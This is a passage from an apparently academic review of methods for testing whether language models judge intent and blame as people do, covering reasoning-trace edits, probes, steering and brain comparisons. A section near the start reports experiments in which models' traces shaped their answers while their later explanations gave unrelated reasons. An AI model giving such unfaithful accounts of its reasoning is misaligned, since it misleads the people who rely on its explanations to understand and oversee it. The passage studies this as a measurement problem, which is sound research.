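None of these tests shows that a sentence in the trace affected the judgment. To test that, a researcher has to change the trace while keeping the story the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

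Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted new reasons into the reasoning traces of three models. For instance, the models almost always included Einstein when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers then began the trace with a decision to leave him out, giving either a bizarre reason (he was human, and the writer hated humans) or a more plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the type of reason.

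The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was bizarre and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. So a trace can determine an answer even when the model's later explanation of that answer is wrong.

This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary moral reasoning, because the inserted text told the model what to answer. A model might obey instructions in its trace without using premises, such as "She did not know," in the same way. *MoReBench* reports that replacing the trace can change which action a model chooses in a moral dilemma, but this result doesn't identify which part of the trace mattered.

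Deleting a single sentence from a trace is unlikely to show whether the judgment depended on what that sentence says. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing one step rarely had a meaningful effect, apparently because traces are redundant and the model could recover the answer from the other steps. If a trace about Grace mentions her ignorance four times, the researcher has to change all four mentions.

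The researcher also has to avoid contradicting the story, since the model might correct the mistake. One solution is to write a story in which the reader has to infer what Grace knew, and to run the model until it has produced some traces with each conclusion. The researcher then cuts each trace off before any verdict, gives it to the model and asks for a rating straight away. The table shows invented results for two models.

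| Trace the model receives (fictitious) | Rating, if it depends on the trace | Rating, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that Grace did not know | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The same trace, reworded | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The same trace without any remark about what she knew | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Concludes that she knew | 6.5 | 3.0 |

The model in the middle column uses the written conclusion about Grace's knowledge. The sentence "she did not know" is not evidence of how the model in the last column judged her. That model may still take her belief into account, because the story remains in the prompt and the model could work out her belief without writing it down.

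### Reasons given before and after a decision

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the reasoning models write before a decision with the explanations they write after it. They gave 85 models 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine survey. With one prompt, the model reasoned and then decided, and with another, it decided and then gave its reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and half deontological, meaning based on duties, rights or fairness (such as treating everyone as equal).

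| | Reasons before the decision | Reasons after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Choices that saved the larger group, when sizes differed | 79% | 64% |

If every reason is either consequentialist or deontological, about 53% of the reasons given before the decision were consequentialist, compared with about 62% of those given after it. According to the study's abstract, reasoning before the decision favored deontological principles, but consequentialist reasons were more common on average in both orders. Deontological reasons were more common only for some kinds of dilemma, such as those about gender.

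The comparison can't establish that models decide on one set of grounds and justify themselves on another, because the two prompts also led to different decisions. Models that decided first saved the larger group less often, so they often had a different choice to explain. Comparing only runs in which both orders led to the same choice would remove this problem. A researcher could also let a model reason and decide, then ask it to explain that decision, and compare the two texts.

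Samway and colleagues also found that the reasons models gave before deciding were more closely related to their choices than the reasons they gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful, but concede that they can't establish causation. Because the correlations compare whole models, they show, for instance, that models which often mention the number of lives tend to save more people, but not that mentioning it produced any particular choice.

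The results have two practical implications for the intent claim. Explanations collected after a rating can't substitute for the reasoning before it. Asking for reasoning can also change the judgments, so a researcher should measure the weights of belief and outcome separately with and without that request.

### Moving between ethical frameworks

If a trace shows the steps of a judgment, we can ask what those steps have in common. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics.

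The leading framework changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and 16% to 18% of traces kept the same one throughout. If each step's framework were picked at random from the five, it would change 80% of the time and stay the same throughout in 0.8% of traces. The changes were therefore frequent but not random. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, which Huang and colleagues suggest may partly reflect the instruction to consider multiple perspectives.

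Many of these changes could be small. At each step, the most prominent framework received an average of only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each framework 20. A slight shift in emphasis could put a different framework in the lead. Huang and colleagues also report a low "faithfulness" score, but it measures whether a model considered the transitions justified, not whether the verdict depended on them. (They looked for the frameworks in the models' activations too.)

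In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, the models' verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and chose their frameworks freely. Requiring a single framework reduced this to 53.4%, about the same as when they didn't reason in steps. Changing the reasoning did affect the verdicts here, although the instruction could have affected them directly. The study had no human group that wrote out the same four steps, so it can't show whether people move between frameworks in the same way.

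Sophisticated moral language is even weaker evidence. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified more than 600 answers from 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86% fell into the top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, compared with roughly 20% for people. The models used this language for all six dilemmas, and Kasat and colleagues infer that training has taught them the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning. That is plausible, but arguments at the same stage can still respond to different facts in each dilemma. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages depend on the reasons for a choice, and either choice can be defended at any stage.

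### How well people explain their own judgments

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

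Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by applying common beliefs about cause and effect, so an observer would give much the same explanation. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test on models, replacing each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain in prediction by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from an average of about 34% to about 31%. Another model could therefore supply most of the useful information, though the models' own explanations had a small, consistent advantage.

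*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found that people judged harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, harm through physical contact as worse than harm without it, and harm used as a means as worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. When asked to justify these differences, people could generally cite action and contact, but not the distinction between means and side effects. The study's method is close to the test used on models, which varies a feature and then checks whether the explanation mentions it. It has the same limitation, because someone may be aware of a principle and still leave it out.

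People had trouble stating the distinction that matters for the intent claim, even though their judgments follow it. Models can learn the principle from philosophers, who have written about it at length, but the models that Nie and colleagues tested showed no clear preference between the two kinds of harm. A model might therefore be able to state a principle that doesn't affect its judgments.

People will even defend positions they didn't take. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave participants a paper survey of moral opinions, then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two statements the participants had rated. When participants reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

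A similar effect would be easy to find in a model. A researcher could change the model's rating of Grace in the conversation from a 2 to a 6 and ask it to explain the rating. If the model defended the 6, it would be doing something that people do, but perhaps only because the conversation was its record of what it had answered. Hall's participants, by contrast, had made the original choice minutes earlier and could have remembered it.

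The shoppers didn't mention that the position of the stockings had influenced their choices, and Turpin's models didn't mention the influence of where the correct answers appeared in the examples. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers habitually look along a row before choosing, and so favor what they see last, whereas the models had picked up a pattern from worked examples. The shoppers and the models share a failure to report an influence, which very different processes can produce.

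### When a trace supports a match

Factor match depends on how ratings change when the story changes, so a trace can't establish it. But traces can help explain a factor weight. Suppose again that a page about an office kitchen mentions Grace's false belief in a single clause, and that on average the belief affects the model's ratings less than people's. If the belief affects the model's ratings as much as people's when the trace mentions it, and not at all otherwise, the model probably weighs the belief as people do but often overlooks it. That supports factor match for stories where the belief is prominent. Researchers can also use traces to find new features to vary.

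Written reasoning supports a claim of process match between a model and humans only if the model's rating depends on the written step and that step corresponds to one that a theory of human judgment describes. Evidence other than people's explanations of their own judgments must also support the human step.

Cushman's two-process account of blame offers a possible test. A researcher could write stories that leave open what Grace believed and what caused her friend's death, then swap the model's reasoning traces for ones that reach different conclusions about each. The account predicts that changing the conclusion about belief will change ratings of both wrongness and blame, and that changing the conclusion about cause will affect blame much more than wrongness. If the ratings followed this pattern, the model would be using separate written conclusions about belief and cause, as people do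 according to the theory. It might have learned the pattern by imitating people, but it would still be taking some of the same steps, at least when it reasons in writing.

A trace that nobody has tested by editing it supports neither kind of match, however sensible it sounds. Neither does a provider's summary or an untested explanation given afterwards. If editing the trace leaves the rating unchanged, the written steps did not produce the rating, and any evidence of process match has to come from the model's activations.

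## Looking inside the model with probes and interventions

If a model keeps track of whether Grace meant to poison her friend, that information should be somewhere in its activations, even if its output doesn't mention it. A researcher can record the activations to look for the information, and change them to test whether it affects the model's output. Both methods require direct access to the model, so outside researchers mostly use models with public parameters, which are often smaller than the leading commercial ones.

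### Training a probe to detect intent

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for the intent claim, a researcher could write 200 stories in which somebody gets hurt, half by accident and half on purpose. She gives each story to the model and records the activations of one layer at the last token, when the model has read the whole text. Each story then has one list of numbers, written h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

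score = w·h + b

A positive score means "intentional" and a negative one means "accidental". Training adjusts w and b until the scores have the right sign for as many stories as possible. A real h contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a story with h = (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as intentional. A story with h = (0.5, 1.0) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the probe classifies it as accidental. The weights also define a *direction* among the activations, the one along which the score rises fastest.

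A probe's accuracy on its training stories tells us almost nothing. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained each probe, which had 2,049 adjustable numbers, on only 64 texts. A probe that flexible can usually separate the texts however they are labeled. Researchers therefore have to test probes on new stories, preferably with new wording. If the accident stories used for training all contain the phrase "had no idea", the ones used for testing should convey the actor's innocence in some other way.

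Several controls help to show what a successful probe has detected:

- Shuffle the labels at random, train the probe again and test it on new stories. It should be right about half the time. If it does better, the test stories probably overlap with the training stories.
- Train another classifier on word counts alone. If it does as well as the probe, the words may explain the probe's success.
- Apply the probe to matched stories with no moral content, such as one in which Grace mistakes salt for sugar. If the probe treats this like the accidental poisoning, it may detect ignorance of any kind.

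As another control, Reblitz-Richardson tested the same network before training. Probes for moral content were right 51% of the time on the untrained network, which is chance, and about 97% of the time after 5,000 steps of training. So the probes relied on something the model had learned.

The four versions of Grace's story reveal another problem. In the accident, Grace's belief is innocent and false. In the deliberate poisoning, it is guilty and true. A probe trained on these two versions might therefore detect whether her belief is true. The other two versions separate the possibilities:

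| Version | Use | Does Grace intend harm? | Is her belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental harm | Training | No | No |
| Intentional harm | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Attempted harm | Test | Yes | No |
| Neutral act | Test | No | Yes |

A probe that detects intent should score attempted harm as positive and the neutral act as negative, while a probe that detects true beliefs would do the opposite.

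Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the activations contain the information. They probably also contain the friend's name and the day of the week, which a probe could detect even though neither should affect the rating.

### What probes have found about moral concepts

Three studies from 2026 looked for moral representations in language models, but none looked for intent. Two draw on *moral foundations theory*, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Rival theories hold that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm.

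Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six foundations on three models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which uses only part of its network for each token. The data for each foundation were 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the pairs from handwritten examples. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer in the smaller OLMo-2, but the test sets were so small that even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

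The study is mainly about how the six moral directions relate to one another. *Cosine similarity* is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the smaller OLMo-2, the average similarity between pairs of moral directions was 0.26, so the directions are distinct but have something in common. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, and the average similarity between those directions was 0.013.

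This control is better than a comparison with random directions, but the shared component might still represent emotion, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are emotionally charged as well as moral. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but did not run the control that would test it, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones. The matching matters because when the non-moral probes all used one shared set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure.

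Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind communities together, form another. The model's directions did not form these groups at any layer. Care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, were the most consistent pair. But the statistical test could not have confirmed the theory at the usual threshold of 0.05. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. The observed p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the predicted groups.

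A further check shows why an intent probe needs new wordings. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the larger OLMo-2 from 30 vignettes published by other researchers. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the original data had a similarity of about 0.41 by the same method. The choice of texts therefore seems to have affected the directions more than the choice of foundation did. The new directions were noisy because each foundation had only five vignettes, and this noise would lower their similarity to the old ones. Still, a direction that a researcher labels "care" may partly represent the style of the examples used to compute it.

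*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger set of 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were pretrained models and the other seven were their post-trained versions. The researchers found each direction by subtracting the average activation for one set of vignettes from the average for another, without training a classifier. They then used these directions to score Reddit posts that people had already labeled by moral foundation.

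In all seven pretrained models, the directions for all five foundations separated the relevant posts from comparison posts. The models had therefore learned something about these distinctions before being trained as assistants. Post-training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family. Some of the separations were slight, even though Yu and colleagues used the layer with the largest separation in each case. At the reported lower bound, a relevant post might outscore a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

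They interpret the separate directions as support for theories with several foundations over theories based on harm alone, which seems premature. When the comparison vignettes come from the other foundations, the subtraction removes whatever all the foundations share, including any common element of harm. Reblitz-Richardson compared each foundation with neutral sentences instead and found a shared component. A model could also learn several moral categories from the way people write, even if people's judgments all depended on harm.

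In the third study, models reasoned about moral scenarios in four written steps. Huang and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict the mix of ethical frameworks in each step, such as 40% Kantian and 30% utilitarian. They measured error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the predicted mix is exactly right. The baseline predicted the mix from the step number alone.

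| Model | Best layer, of 81 | Probe's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17 | 0.137 | 0.165 |

The probes reduced the error by roughly a fifth. The exact layers are uncertain, because 26 of Llama's layers did almost equally well and the probes for 23 of Qwen's later layers failed to train properly. It is also unclear how much the probes reveal beyond the text. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations just after the model wrote each step, and another model labeled the frameworks from the same text. A probe might succeed by detecting that the model had just written "duty" or "benefit". Comparing it with a classifier given only the written step would show how much the activations add.

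### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, a researcher can perform an *intervention*, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the judgment changes as predicted. Suppose v is the direction for intent, scaled to length 1. The amount of intent in an activation is then v·h, and there are three common ways to change it:

- Add the direction: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. This is also called *steering*.
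- Remove the direction: h′ = h − (v·h)v.
- Swap activations, by recording them for one story and inserting them while the model reads another. The researcher can swap the whole of h or only the part along v.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so the amount of v in h is v·h = 2. Adding αv to h with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the amount to 5. Removing the direction from h gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the amount to 0. If another story has an amount of −1, replacing h's component along v with that story's component gives (0.2, −1.4).

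If the intent claim is right, the model should blame Grace more when a researcher replaces its representation of her intent in the accident story with the one from the deliberate poisoning. A probe for the outcome should give the same reading, because the friend is poisoned in both stories. If the outcome reading also changes, the intervention has altered more than intent, and the change in blame is hard to interpret.

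A rise in blame for one story isn't enough, because the direction might simply make the model harsher. The researcher should set the represented intent to "guilty" in all four versions. The table uses the same invented ratings as before.

| Version | Rating before (fictitious) | Rating after, if v represents intent | Rating after, if v represents harshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
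| Accidental harm | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Attempted harm | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Intentional harm | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If v represents intent, the two innocent versions get the ratings of their guilty counterparts, and the ratings of the guilty versions don't change. The researcher can also ask the model factual questions. After the intervention, it should be more likely to answer that Grace knew about the poison, but no more likely to answer that her friend survived. Random directions of the same length should have little effect on the ratings or the answers.

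Steering with a large α can push activations far outside their normal range, where a model may give strange answers for reasons unrelated to intent. Swapping uses values that have occurred naturally, although it can still create unusual combinations. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Changing one layer at one token could have no effect even if the model relies on Grace's intent, because the model may hold the same information in several places, or later layers may retrieve it again from the words of the story.

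### What steering has shown so far

Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that moral directions affect a model's answers. They added each direction to the model's activations and had the model answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which was designed to measure how much people value moral foundations such as care and loyalty. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers rose or fell almost linearly with the strength of the intervention.

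The researchers also used *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. In one Llama model, some of the features related to care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Yu and colleagues combined the ten features closest to each moral direction and steered with the result. This had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 comparisons across four models.

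These interventions show that the directions have a causal role, but not that the model weighs care as a person would when judging what somebody did. A questionnaire about values doesn't include a case to judge, such as the one about Grace and the poison, and a model might endorse statements about care only because the intervention makes it more likely to produce text about care. The directions were also not very selective, since steering changed the models' answers about political ideology and values in general. Yu and colleagues expected this because moral foundations and political views are related in people. A test of the intent claim, however, has to be selective enough to change intent without changing the outcome.

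Huang and colleagues obtained mixed results from steering two models. They steered with the average difference in activations between reasoning that mostly kept to one ethical framework and reasoning that moved between frameworks. Before steering, Qwen and Llama were both slightly more accurate when they kept to one framework. Steering at the layer where the probe performed best increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but turned Llama's 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point deficit. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could account for some of the difference.

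They also estimated the effect of steering at 14 layers in each model by changing stored activations and applying the probe again. The largest estimated effects were at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where the probes were most accurate (63 and 17, respectively). Since the models generated no text in this analysis, it can't show where steering would work best in practice. But it suggests that probe accuracy alone isn't enough to choose where to intervene.

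### Testing a proposed procedure

An intervention on intent alone can show that a model uses intent, but a claim of process match usually concerns several steps. *Causal abstraction* is a method for testing whether a model carries out a whole proposed procedure. The researcher writes out the procedure, assigns each variable to some part of the model's activations, and swaps those parts between stories. If the assignment is right, the model's rating after each swap should match the rating the procedure gives when the same variable changes.

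Consider two procedures that produce the same invented ratings. One works out what Grace believes, works out what happens, and combines the two:

rating = 1 + 4.5 × (she believes it is poison) + 1 × (it is poison)

Each expression in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. The other procedure classifies the story as one of four types and looks up the rating for that type. The two procedures cannot be distinguished by any set of ratings for the four versions.

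Now take the accident, which has a rating of 2.0, and swap in activations from the attempted harm, which has a rating of 5.5. The procedures predict different results:

| What the researcher swaps into the accident | Procedure with separate variables | Procedure with four types |
|---|---|---|
| The part for Grace's belief | 6.5 | No such part |
| The part for the outcome | 1.0 | No such part |
| Everything the rating depends on | 5.5 | 5.5 |

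If the model combines separate representations, swapping only the belief creates a story in which Grace correctly believes the powder is poison. The rating should then be 6.5, which neither original story receives. If the model represented only the type of story, it could give 2.0 or 5.5, depending on the type, but there would be no reason to expect 6.5. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of stories and calculates how often the rating matches the prediction.

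The main danger is that some assignment of parts to variables fits by chance, because the researcher can search many layers, many tokens and an unlimited number of directions. The researcher should find the parts with one set of stories and test them on another. It also helps to search just as freely for the variables of a rival procedure. If the rival fits equally well, the test hasn't distinguished between the two.

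This evidence bears first on process match, because it concerns the representations and steps that lead to a judgment. It also handles imitation better than the behavioral tests do. A model that predicts what typical readers would say might do so by representing Grace's belief and the harm, then combining them. If so, it takes those steps, whatever its training rewarded. If it instead predicts readers' answers from word patterns alone, swapping a representation of belief should not produce the ratings expected under the proposed procedure. A successful test supports process match only for the steps in that procedure. The model might still take extra steps that people don't, such as adjusting its answer to suit an audience.

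Even a perfect result for the formula above would count as a process match only if people represent belief and outcome separately and add them. To test Cushman's two-process account, the researcher would also need a variable for whether Grace caused the harm.

### Intent in the human brain

Neuroscientists have used methods similar to probes to study how people's brains represent intent. *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in which researchers scanned 53 adults while they read about accidental and intentional harms. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. The researchers split each person's data in half and compared the patterns in one half with those in the other, both for harms of the same kind and for accidental against intentional harms.

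If a region distinguishes the two kinds of harm, its activity patterns for the same kind should be more alike than its patterns for different kinds. In the right temporoparietal junction, the average similarity (on a transformed correlation scale) was 0.96 for the same kind and 0.81 for different kinds. The researchers found no reliable difference in the other three regions they examined, all of which are associated with thinking about other minds.

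The experiments expressed intent in different ways. One described a cousin's peanut allergy and then told participants either "you had no idea" or "you definitely knew". In others, a character believed that some ground beef was safe or that it was rotten. The effect appeared with both kinds of wording, so it is less likely to depend on particular words. But Koster-Hale and colleagues compared patterns only within each experiment. A probe trained on one wording that succeeded on the other would be stronger evidence.

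Among 29 participants, those whose patterns differed more between accidental and intentional harms also distinguished the two more sharply in their moral judgments, with a correlation of 0.6. In 16 autistic adults, the researchers found no difference between the patterns for the two kinds of harm, and these participants blamed accidental harm somewhat more than the comparison group did. Koster-Hale and colleagues conclude that the region represents one input to moral judgment, not the judgment itself.

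Comparison with a model is complicated because the patterns did not distinguish neutral acts from failed attempts to harm, although these differ in intention just as accidents and intentional harms do. The scanner may have missed a real difference, or the region may represent something narrower than intent. A model component that distinguished all four of Grace's stories by intention would fit the intent claim very well, but it wouldn't reproduce the human result.

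Decoding from the brain has the same weakness as a probe, because a readable pattern might play no part in the judgment. Experiments by Young and colleagues address this by disrupting the right temporoparietal junction with magnetic pulses. Participants relied less on the actor's mental state, whether they received the pulses shortly before or while judging. Young and colleagues compared these effects with those of pulses to a control site, so the discomfort of the procedure is unlikely to explain them. According to MIT News, the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe said that the pulses bias moral judgments without completely reversing them.

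Later studies used weak electric currents instead. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that stimulating either the right or the left junction reduced the role of beliefs. The studies differ over which judgments change most. Young's most striking effect was on attempted harm, whereas *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* reports a change in how people use mitigating circumstances. It also notes that only a handful of studies have tested whether the region has a causal role in moral judgment, and that most of the evidence is correlational.

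People also seem to represent intent differently for different kinds of wrongdoing. *When minds matter for moral judgment* (Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues, 2015) found that brain activity encoded intent for harmful acts but not for impure ones such as incest. This fits the finding that people rely less on intention when judging purity violations. It also suggests a further test for models, since a model could represent intent equally well for both kinds of act and still give it less weight when judging impure acts.

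### Comparing patterns in models and brains

A model's activations and a brain scan have no units in common, so a researcher can't compare them number by number. With *representational similarity analysis*, she instead measures how different each pair of stories is in the model and how different the same pair is in a brain region. If the same pairs are very different in both, the model and the brain region organize the stories in a similar way.

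Grace's four stories form six pairs. In the table, 0 means a pair looks identical and 1 means it looks very different. The last column measures how many words differ between the texts.

| Pair of stories | Brain region (fictitious) | Model layer (fictitious) | Wording (fictitious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, accidental | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neutral, attempted | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neutral, intentional | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
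| Accidental, attempted | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accidental, intentional | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Attempted, intentional | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The brain region's correlation with the model layer is 0.91, but its correlation with the wording is 0.92, so the first figure is not, on its own, strong evidence that both the region and the layer represent Grace's intention. In these invented stories, the sentence about Grace's belief is longer than the one about the outcome, so a system that registered only the words would also put the innocent versions close together. Da Pelo and colleagues raised the same objection to the brain evidence for Centaur.

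The researcher can reduce this problem by using stories that express the same intention in different words and different intentions in almost the same words. She can then check whether the similarity between model and brain remains after she accounts for wording, length and emotional tone. She should also compare the model with several brain regions, because a similarity to all of them would be little evidence of a specific link to the region that represents intent.

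Some of the human data for such a comparison already exist. *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations* (Brown, Dungan and colleagues) provides brain scans of people reading about harm and purity violations, along with links to programs for representational similarity analysis. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) studied how patterns across the human cortex reflect the organization of moral violations. A researcher could give a model the same texts in the same four segments and record its activations after each segment.

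Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Karami, Zandi and Hatami that claims that models and people align in their neural as well as their behavioral moral structure. Such an alignment wouldn't show that the model or the brain uses the shared structure to reach a judgment, and different computations could produce the same pattern of similarities.

### What a mechanism match would require

A successful intervention on a model can support process match, but it doesn't identify a part of the brain that does the same job as a part of the model. To establish mechanism match, a researcher has to state which parts correspond and then show that disrupting them has matching effects in both systems.

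The human experiments suggest how to do this. Koster-Hale and colleagues located the right temporoparietal junction in each participant by finding where activity was higher for stories about people's beliefs than for stories about physical representations such as photographs and maps. A researcher could use the same stories to find a component of a model, before looking at any moral judgments, so that she couldn't simply choose the component that gave the result she wanted. The component would then need to meet several further conditions:

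| Finding in people | Corresponding test in the model |
|---|---|
| Patterns in the region distinguish accidental from intentional harm. | A probe on the component distinguishes them in new wordings. |
| Disrupting the region makes failed attempts to harm seem more permissible. | Disrupting the component makes the model more lenient towards failed attempts. |
| Disrupting a nearby region leaves judgments almost unchanged. | Disrupting a similar component elsewhere has little effect. |
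| Disruption biases judgments without completely reversing them. | Disruption of a comparable strength changes ratings by a comparable amount. |

A comparable strength is hard to define. Magnetic pulses disturb a whole region and can't insert a chosen belief, so adding noise to a component or partly removing its output would be closer to the human experiment than a precise swap. The researcher could set the strength with a different task, such as ordinary questions about false beliefs, then use it for moral judgments. The component would also need to be connected to other components in a comparable way, for example by receiving information about what a character saw and passing on information that affects blame.

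None of the three 2026 model studies attempts this. Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues intervened on models but did not match the parts they changed to parts of the brain. Reblitz-Richardson added noise to activations to test how robust the probes were, not how the model's moral judgments would change. The human studies provide a specific prediction about what disrupting a belief-tracking component should do, which researchers could test on an existing open model.

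A negative result would count against mechanism match but not necessarily against process match, because the same process can be implemented in different ways (multiple realizability). A model might represent Grace's belief and combine it with the outcome as people do, but spread that computation across many components. Disrupting any one of them might then leave the judgment unchanged, even though swapping the representation of her belief changed it as the human theory predicts.
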